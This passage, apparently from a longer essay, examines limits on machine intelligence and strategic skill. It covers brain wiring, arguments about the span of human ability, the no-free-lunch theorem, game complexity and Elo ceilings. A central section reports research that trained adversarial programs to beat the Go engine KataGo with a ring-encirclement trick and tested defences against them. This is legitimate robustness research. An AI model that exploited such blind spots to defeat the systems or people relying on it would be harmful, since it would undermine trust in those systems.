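Adding neurons creates a wiring problem. If every neuron connected to every other, ten times as many neurons would need about a hundred times as many connections. Real brains avoid this by connecting mostly nearby cells, but wiring still takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Hofman puts the share of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons, at 9 per cent in pygmy marmosets and 35 per cent in humans. It would reach about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

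He estimates that a brain built this way would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. Beyond that, longer delays and poorer connections would cancel the benefit of extra cells. He nevertheless says that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with his estimate that capacity could keep growing until the brain was more than twice as large. The estimate also extrapolates from trends among living primates to a brain size that none of them has.

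In his review, Hofman also disagrees with part of the popular argument. He thinks childbirth is unlikely to limit the size of the human brain, and he cites calculations that heat and energy would not do so until the brain was at least ten times its present size. If he is right, wiring is the tighter constraint, but it applies to brains made of neurons, and its severity depends on their design. Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that primate neurons, unlike those of most other mammals, stay small in species with larger brains. Humans therefore fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms.

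Some evidence suggests that evolution has already found a very good design for neurons. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look quite different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement. When separate lines of evolution arrive at the same solution, biologists often take it as a sign that little is left to improve. However, evolution could only modify the parts it had, and an arrangement that suits slow, noisy axons may not suit electronic circuits. Laughlin doubts that even brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

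### The narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different argument that the best humans do not mark a special point on the scale of intelligence. By measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution involved, he argues, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, though people tend to imagine it as about as wide as the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI system that took decades to reach the level of an average person might therefore pass Einstein almost immediately afterward.

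Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, compared this argument with the record of AI progress. In one field after another, computers took decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance. Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst players to beating the best. She found that Go programs had also improved gradually before the final jump that at first made Go seem to support the argument. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol.

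Grace attributes differences in human ability partly to harmful mutations, which arise in each generation and which natural selection removes only slowly. Similarly, breaking random parts in copies of a machine would make the copies vary widely in quality, but that variation wouldn't show how hard it is to build a better machine. If so, the wide spread of human ability is poor evidence of how hard it would be to surpass. The explanation also implies that even the best living people fall short of what the human design allows, since they carry harmful mutations too. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle raise intelligence a hundred standard deviations above the average. That figure can't be treated as a measurement, because it extends a scale for comparing people far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

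The range of chess skill may also be wide, even if brains are nearly alike, because brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares a chess player to a child who has an expensive gaming computer but is allowed to use it only for Minecraft, and who builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game. The calculator is very slow even though the computer is powerful. Beginners may similarly use a tiny part of their brains' power on chess, and masters much more.

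A reader of the essay suggested that progress took fifty years because the programs used an inefficient method. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move multiplied the number of positions, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in depth. Human experts, by contrast, discard most moves at a glance. On this account, a program with better judgement could cross the same range much faster.

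Or the human range may really be wide. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is not much smaller than the gap of 550 between the smallest brain in the sample and a large chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky's picture depends on the choice of scale, and nobody has a scale for general intelligence that would settle the question.

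His argument and Grace's evidence are mostly about how long machines take to cross the range of human ability. Neither identifies anything that would stop a machine at the top of that range or shows how far ability can extend beyond it.

### Walsh's doubts and Yampolskiy's reply

The computer scientist Toby Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near a limit, but little reason to suppose that the limit lies far beyond it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but disputed the idea that machine intelligence would then grow exponentially without check. He thinks limits may come from the complexity of intelligence itself as well as from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain and group sizes that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

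Dunbar's number matters to anyone who builds coalitions, but it comes from a correlation with brain size, so it is a poor example of a limit on minds in general. Walsh's main point is stronger. Yampolskiy's only answer to it is that limits may be too distant to matter in practice, which is only a possibility. The constraints on neurons make it more likely that there is some room above the human level, because wiring, energy and lifespan would restrict a brain whether or not a better mind was possible, but we can't tell from them how much room there is.

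The two also disagree about diminishing returns. If each improvement adds half as much as the one before, Walsh points out, an AI system can improve itself forever without ever getting beyond twice its original ability:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Yampolskiy replies that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as in the harmonic series:

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

Both sums are correct, and which one resembles AI research is an empirical question. A system that followed the harmonic series would need more than 12,000 rounds of improvement to reach ten times its original ability, so in practice it might look much like a system with a ceiling.

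Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and he considers this one of his strongest objections. Yampolskiy answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he concedes that further improvement may not be possible and calls this probably the strongest of the objections. It counts against an intelligence explosion, but a superhuman strategist could exist without one because human engineers could make the improvements themselves, as Walsh expects they may have to.

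### Is intelligence a single scale?

As discussed earlier, Kevin Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), a version of the same essay published in *Wired*, compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with humans on the top rung. Kelly doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unimpressive in other ways. He argues that each kind of thinking has its own limit and that there is no evidence that any kind can grow forever.

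Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each thing than a specialist. He says that even human minds are specialised for survival on this planet and are only a small part of the range of possible minds.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for intelligence that scores an agent by its performance on all possible problems, with more weight on simpler ones. In an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel observes that every human would score rather low on it, since most possible problems are things like finding two matching pixels on a television screen. The definition is coherent, but it is a poor way to predict who would win an election.

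Comparing strategists does not require a general scale of intelligence, because contests have winners. If a machine reliably beats the best human strategists from equal positions, it is a better strategist in those contests, even if it is worse at other tasks. Kelly's objection is stronger against inferring strategic skill from general intelligence. High scores in mathematics and programming do not show that a system can judge an ally's loyalty.

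He also criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Similarly, a strategist may have to send scouts, run a poll or wait for a rival to act. A better reasoner might need fewer such tests, but it would still need some.

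### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel makes a broader version of the trade-off argument. He thinks no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story, factor enormous numbers and also plan world domination. He imagines an organism that survives heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism is easy to describe but impossible to build, and he thinks the same is true of a superintelligence. He supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem from mathematics.

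Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved it for search problems. Take a finite set of options, and let a function f give each one a score from a finite set of possible scores. A search method examines options one at a time, can use the scores it has seen to choose the next, and never examines the same option twice. For any two methods a and b, any number of examinations m and any sequence of scores d,

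Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where P is the probability that the method sees that sequence and each sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all possible problems, then, no method beats any other, or even random choice, on any measure that depends only on the scores seen. Similar theorems hold for learning from examples.

For example, if each of three closed boxes is either empty or contains a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who may open two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, whichever boxes they open and in whatever order.

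Now suppose the boxes change between empty and full at most once along the row. This regularity rules out two arrangements, the one with a coin only in the middle and the one with coins only at the ends. Opening the two end boxes now finds a coin in five of the remaining six arrangements, while opening two neighbouring boxes finds one in only four. Opening the end boxes is the better method because it fits the regularity.

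Real problems are full of regularities. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the no-free-lunch theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems only if every reshuffling of the scores among the options gives another problem in the set. A set of real terrain maps does not meet this condition, because randomly shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps destroys its slopes and valleys. They conclude that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

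Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how regular a data set is by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce it. The chance that random data can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000, but real data sets can be compressed a great deal. The team also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still found patterns, although the tables had no visual structure. This suggests that different subjects share enough regularity for one kind of learner to do well in many of them.

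The theorem still matters in a world with regularities. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert stresses that the theorem was never a claim that all problems are equally likely, and that showing they are not doesn't tell us which method is best. A method succeeds to the extent that its built-in assumptions match the problems it meets. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that some methods outperform others if simpler problems are more likely. Wolpert replies that this is itself an assumption about the world. He is right, but human brains depend on such assumptions too, so the theorem gives people no advantage over machines.

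For some strategic problems the theorem fails even without regularities. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* studies programs that train by self-play to produce a champion, and judges each champion by its result against the most damaging reply. Suppose a program has tried every reply to one move and the worst result is a draw. If it then finds that one reply to a second move makes it lose, it can stop examining the second move, because the first is safer. A program that skips the remaining replies does better than one that checks them, averaged over all possible games.

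Another version of the no-free-lunch theorem is a more serious concern for a machine strategist. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes results showing that every learner fails at some tasks on which other learners succeed. Such tasks may never come up in ordinary life, but an opponent can look for them.

Hoel says he does not want to rely on the theorem, because it covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are. He relies instead on the broader principle that improvement in one respect requires a loss in another. A reader replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so a mind can improve in many ways at once until trade-offs begin, and humans may be far from that point. The same reader noted that a machine could give up skills that evolution needed, such as throwing stones at mammoths, in exchange for predicting the stock market. Software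 can also combine specialized programs, with another program choosing which to use. Hoel has since added a note acknowledging that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. He expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Limits of minds and limits of methods

Some limits apply to every mind. Some problems are undecidable, so no procedure can solve every case, and Walsh notes that more computing power won't change that. Others can be solved in principle but need so much computation that even exponential progress doesn't help, and some of these have no good approximations either. Yampolskiy answers that a mind need not solve such problems to count as superintelligent. They are no easier for people, so they can't by themselves keep machines below the human level.

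The need for huge amounts of training data looks like a limit of present methods. People learn to negotiate and command in less than a million hours. Griffiths points out that the comparison with machines slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because evolution did part of the learning before they were born. Still, people show that a physical system can learn these skills without thousands of years of text, although nobody yet knows how to build a machine that can.

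The lack of automatic checks, which Ord thinks may hold AI back outside mathematics and programming, is a harder case. Human strategists also learn without a reliable score for each decision. They use their own experience, other people's accounts and long arguments about what went wrong, so automatic checks can't be necessary for reaching the human level, though they may be necessary for going far beyond it. A general who won may have had a good plan or good luck, and if the surviving evidence fits both explanations equally well, no learner can tell from it which is true.

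## Chess, Go and the cost of perfect play

Chess and Go lack most of the difficulties of war and politics. Both players see the whole position, neither game involves chance, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of games which moves tend to win. The main remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed for search, which means examining possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. No computer can complete the search that would guarantee perfect play in chess or Go, but machines still play both games far better than people do.

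### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead d half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one player, therefore means examining about 35^d sequences. That is 1,225 sequences for two half-moves, 1.5 million for four and nearly 3 quadrillion for ten. A thousand times more computing power adds only

log 1000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9

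half-moves, or about one more move by each side.

Pruning, which drops a move once a single reply refutes it, saves a program much of this work. If the program always examined the best move first, it would need only about the square root of 35^d sequences. Each half-move would then multiply the work by about 6 instead of 35, and a thousand times more computing power would add about four half-moves. Real programs fall short of this because the best move isn't known in advance.

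In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, surround territory, and capture enemy stones by filling every free point next to them. A typical position offers about 250 moves, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a program search little more than one turn further ahead, or two and a half turns with ideal pruning.

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can save work by storing its results and reusing them. But chess still has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If the New Carlisle data centre could process one position per arithmetic operation, it would need more than a million times the age of the universe to process them all. Lloyd's kilogram of matter, with all its energy used for computation, would take about a microsecond, though its memory could not hold the results. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, which would take the same kilogram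 about 10¹²¹ seconds.

Computers have proved the result of perfect play in Go only for boards of up to 30 points, while a full-size board has 361. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that solves the 5×5 board in 16 minutes. The previous best program took more than five hours with a similar number of processes. Most of the difficulty comes from a rule that forbids players to recreate any earlier position. Two games can reach the same position by different routes and leave the players with different legal moves, so a result stored from one game may be wrong in the other. Kharma and Schintke proved that a stored win remains valid unless the winner would have to create a position that has already occurred. Applying this theorem made the search about 6,000 times smaller than reusing results only when the histories matched exactly.

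Perfect play also depends on the exact rules. On a 4×7 Go board, the first player wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule, but Kharma and Schintke found that the margin falls to 12 under a stricter one.

### What the complexity theorems prove

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. To apply it to chess, mathematicians imagine n × n boards, with more pieces on larger ones, and ask whether a given player can force a win from a given position. This generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. It belongs to the class EXPTIME, which contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than 2 raised to some power of n, such as 2 to the n³. It is also as hard as any problem in that class, because an efficient procedure can translate every other EXPTIME problem into a chess position.

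According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved this for chess in 1981, and Robson proved it for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the chess proof. The proof starts from an abstract game in which each player controls some true-or-false variables and changes one each turn, and logical formulas determine who loses. Earlier work had shown that this game is EXPTIME-complete. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built a switch out of chess pieces for each variable, so that White can force a win exactly when the first player of the abstract game can. A fast method for chess would therefore also solve the abstract game quickly, which is impossible.

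This is stronger than most results about hard problems, because many of those rest on the unproved assumption that certain classes of problem differ. Demaine and Hearn point out in their survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* that EXPTIME-completeness is one of the few true lower bounds, since it implies that every possible method, including any not yet discovered, takes exponential time in the worst case.

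However, the theorem applies only to boards that keep growing. Ordinary chess has a fixed board and finitely many positions, so in theory a computer could solve it in a fixed, though extremely long, time. The theorem is also about the hardest positions, which may look nothing like those in real games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein thought players would struggle to reach the positions used in their proof from any reasonable start.

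Small changes to the rules can also move a game from one class to another. Bläser and Czerner explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) that generalised chess becomes PSPACE-complete under a suitable version of the rule that declares a draw after many moves without progress. PSPACE covers problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, and nobody has proved that they require exponential time. Banning repeated positions puts chess in a higher class that needs exponential memory, because the players must keep track of all earlier positions. Robson's result for Go assumes Japanese rules. For Chinese rules, which ban repetition, the question has been open for more than 40 years. Bläser and Czerner settled it only for a version in which the players receive a compact description of all earlier positions.

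### Does complexity put a cap on machine intelligence?

Because hard problems take so much computation, some writers conclude that machines can never think much better than people. The technologist Ramez Naam points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet exact simulations in chemistry are still out of reach. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues that computers will never be able to solve some mathematical problems, so people who can make progress on them will never lack work.

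*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, restates such remarks as a series of premises. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes, and nobody can solve hard problems unless they are small. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. It will gain only slightly more from doing so, and these gains will make little difference in the long run.

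Gwern disputes nearly every step of Myhrvold's argument. Complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of cities. Programs have nevertheless found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The games Myhrvold mentions, chess and Go, are also counterexamples, because they are hard in this sense and machines already beat everyone at both.

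Complexity classes also don't account for a machine's speed. Two players may face the same exponential growth while one works a million times faster. By the arithmetic above, the faster player could look four to eight half-moves further ahead in chess, which would decide most games between players of equal judgement. Gwern cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving hard problems perfectly, since they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

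Like Yampolskiy's answer to Walsh, this reply refutes the claim that complexity keeps machines near the human level. It doesn't show that machines will be much better strategists, and Gwern agrees that working out a real limit would take a detailed study of how computation turns into ability and ability into results.

Gwern's point about typical cases needs a qualification for strategy. He mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than its rivals but very slow on certain lists, so an attacker who chooses the list can bring a computer to a halt. Unlike a delivery company planning its routes, a strategist faces an opponent who looks for weak spots. Good average performance may therefore not be enough, though finding those weak spots can also take a lot of computation.

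### Learning to judge a position

Since nobody can search chess to the end, programs look several moves ahead and then estimate which side is better off. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers wrote the rules for its estimates with help from grandmasters. This approach did not carry over to Go, where there are many more moves to examine and nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead.

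AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, learned to make that judgement. Its neural networks trained first on human games and then on games against copies of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the second game it played the now famous Move 37, which almost no professional would have considered. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the move as evidence that systems trained by reward can find strategies without human precedent.

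The following year DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It won 28 games and drew 72 in its first published chess match, against the leading program Stockfish. Critics said that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind ran a match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero won through better judgement, since it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

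*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo, a freely available Go program that works in much the same way. Given a position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. KataGo then builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each step it follows moves that the network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far, with a preference for those it has examined less. When it reaches a new position, it doesn't play the game to the end but uses the network's estimate of the chance of winning to update its evaluation of every move that led there. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

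The search usually picks better moves than the network would pick alone. During training, KataGo adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and who eventually won. The improved network makes the next search better, and that search provides better examples for the next round of training. The network thus learns to find, without search, many of the moves that once required it. Even with no search, the network that Wang and colleagues tested was about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players.

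Stockfish has also used a small neural network since 2020, combined with very fast search. The best chess engines are rated above 3,600 on lists based on games between programs, while Magnus Carlsen, probably the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2,882. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the engines are clearly stronger. By 2018, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, teams of people and programs no longer played better than programs alone.

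### Games with a ceiling

If a game must end and both players can see everything, perfect play always leads to the same result. In principle, anyone could find that result by working backwards from the final positions. At each earlier position, they would pick the option with the best result for the player to move, until they reached the start of the game.

Sometimes people know which player can win a game without knowing the winning moves. In Hex, players take turns claiming hexagons and try to join opposite sides of the board, and a draw is impossible. Demaine and Hearn retell John Nash's proof that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could claim any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. An extra hexagon never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show which moves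 win on a large board.

Researchers have gone further with checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that perfect play by both sides from the standard starting position leads to a draw. They had to examine only a small fraction of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. To prove that a player can avoid losing, a program needs to find just one good move for that player in each position, along with an answer to every reply.

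The result allows a rare comparison between a great human player and perfect play. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. A perfect machine would probably have drawn nearly every game against him, because it could win only when he made a mistake. A machine could therefore be superhuman at checkers, but only slightly, because the best human was already close to perfect.

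### What a chess rating can measure

For chess, where nobody knows the perfect strategy, ratings give a rough idea of how far away it might be. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player's average score will be

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players score 0.5 each, and a lead of 400 points gives a score of about 0.91.

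*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the formula to Carlsen's peak rating and the 3,358 rating of Komodo, a leading engine in 2016. The 476-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 0.94. Without draws, an engine that won 94 per cent of games would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Draws complicate the calculation, but the example shows how a modest advantage in each game can make winning a series nearly certain.

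Draws also limit how far apart two players can be. Suppose someone draws 2 per cent of games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The weaker player's average score is 0.01 and the perfect player's is 0.99. Putting 0.99 into the formula gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.99/0.01) ≈ 798

so the perfect player can be no more than about 800 points ahead. The more often the weaker player draws, the smaller the possible gap:

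| Share of games drawn against perfect play, the rest lost | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 800 points |
| 20% | about 380 points |
| 50% | about 190 points |
| 90% | about 35 points |

Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, thinks no player will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4,000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), he argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a player who sees far enough ahead can always draw, even against a stronger opponent. Most experts also believe that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it. Friedel's figure of 4,000 is an estimate that he doesn't derive. A reader who had extrapolated from the rising share of draws between engines replied that the limit was about 3,800, or perhaps closer to 3,700.

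By the formula, an engine rated 3,650 would score about 0.12 against a player rated 4,000, which means drawing roughly a quarter of its games if it never won. Top engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from openings that favour one side. If they would also draw most of their games against a perfect player, the ceiling is well below 4,000. But engines of similar design may share weaknesses that a perfect player would exploit, so their draws with each other are only weak evidence that they would draw with a perfect player.

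A perfect player never loses a drawn position, but it might choose dull moves that let a weak opponent draw. A player who sets traps could score more points against the same opponents and so earn a higher rating. The highest possible rating therefore depends on the opponents, even though the result of perfect play is fixed.

Rating curves can also give a misleading impression of how quickly machines are improving. Engine ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, and Ord objects to papers that therefore call progress in chess merely linear. The Elo scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. If ratings level off near a ceiling, progress will no longer be linear in ratings or exponential in odds.

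### More computation and more strength

In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured how playing strength in Hex depends on computation by training many AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Strength rose steadily with the computation used in training, then flattened out at perfect play. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Each step up in board size took about seven times as much computation to reach perfect play. Jones also found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

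Go programs also show that search and training can substitute for each other. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move. They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, using far less computation. It needed 32,768 visits, more than 500 times as many, to reach the level of the top human players, a slightly lower standard than superhuman play.

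Go players express differences in skill as handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Professionals who have tried generally estimate that they need two or three stones to have an even chance against the best programs. In January 2018, FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and still won. Before strong programs existed, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect opponent. If that guess was about right, the best programs are already most of the way from professional level to perfect play. Wang and colleagues give a looser limit on the advantage of perfect play. They say that a professional with nine stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

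These estimates describe ordinary games, in which both sides try to play well. A player who aims only to find the machine's mistakes can get very different results.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy and could run that copy's network to see how it would respond in any position. Training took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

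Wang and colleagues' first attacker exploited a quirk in scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early. When they added a rule that prevented this, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Further training against the protected program revealed a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger and typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the whole group, often until one move before.

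The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above the level of any human. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on good home hardware.

Yet amateurs can easily beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly. The Elo formula would convert its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo into a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, which wrongly implies that it would beat amateurs too. Elo ratings assume that strength lies on a single scale, but here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

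People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other people used the same idea to beat several other leading programs. The attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

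KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after another round of training it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was training on more of these positions, which newer versions of KataGo had already done. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and another version of KataGo took turns learning from each other. The third was replacing the usual network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

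| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, after first defence | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
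| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The table includes more than one attacking program, because each new defence required more training. Most used a variation of the ring, but one exploited an unrelated weakness. That attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the ban on repetition prevented KataGo from recapturing, and it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

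The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the version with nine rounds of training in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computation. They think training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability, though finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

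The vision transformer failed in the same way, so the usual type of network can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent with the same strengths and way of choosing moves may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

KataGo is therefore superhuman against people who try to outplay it, but not against someone who has learned the ring trick. The risk to a machine strategist in war or politics would depend on what its opponents could learn about it beforehand. Wang and colleagues' attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A general can't fight the same war thousands of times against a copy of the enemy, and an enemy who has lost once will usually try something else. But an opponent who got hold of the machine, or bought a copy from its owner, could practise against it in simulation. The human expert's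 wins also show that once someone has found a weakness, others can exploit it without the computing power needed to find it.

Both teams suggest looking beyond ordinary self-play for a remedy. One option is to train against a population of different opponents. Another is to borrow methods from poker and Stratego, where players hide information from each other and opponents can exploit a predictable strategy.

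## Games with hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see, and a general may have only a rough idea of where the enemy is. Players in this situation have to form beliefs about what the opponent holds and avoid revealing too much themselves. Machines now beat the best humans at several such games. But luck plays a larger part in them than in chess or Go, so even a perfect player would lose some games.

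### Why ordinary search fails

The simplest way to adapt a chess program to cards would be to sample many possible deals, solve each one as if all the cards lay face up, and choose the action with the best average result. This method leads to an error that researchers call strategy fusion, in which the program plans to act differently in situations that it will be unable to tell apart. For example, suppose a player can either take 2 coins or open one of two sealed envelopes, one holding 3 coins and the other nothing. In every sampled deal the full envelope is known, so the program calculates that opening an envelope will yield 3 coins and turns down the 2. In reality it would open the wrong envelope half the time and average 1.5 coins. The program would also never bluff, because a bluff can't work on an opponent who sees the cards.

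Beliefs about the opponent's hand cause a deeper difficulty. A bet suggests a strong hand only if the opponent would bet less often with a weak one. The value of calling the bet therefore depends on what the opponent would have done with cards they don't hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, contrast this with chess, where it is at least clear in principle that a player should choose the move that leads to the most valuable position. With hidden information, a position has no fixed value until someone specifies how both players behave, including in situations that never arose.

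### A small bluffing game

Ann and Bob each put one coin in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and only she sees it. Bob's card is always a middle one, which beats a low card and loses to a high one. Ann can check or bet one more coin. If she checks, they compare cards and the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can either fold and give up the pot or call by adding a coin, in which case they compare cards.

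| Ann's card and action | Her gain if Bob would fold | Her gain if Bob would call |
|---|---|---|
| High, bets | +1 | +2 |
| High, checks | +1 | +1 |
| Low, bets (a bluff) | +1 | −2 |
| Low, checks | −1 | −1 |

Ann should always bet with a high card, since she never does worse than by checking. What remains is how often to bluff with a low one. Let b be the probability that she does. Her average gain per round is

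b if Bob always folds, and (1 − b)/2 if Bob always calls.

Bob can hold her average winnings to zero by folding to every bet if she never bluffs, or by calling every bet if she always bluffs. She does best when her average winnings are the same whether Bob calls or folds, which happens at b = 1/3. By bluffing with a third of her low cards, she wins an average of a third of a coin per round.

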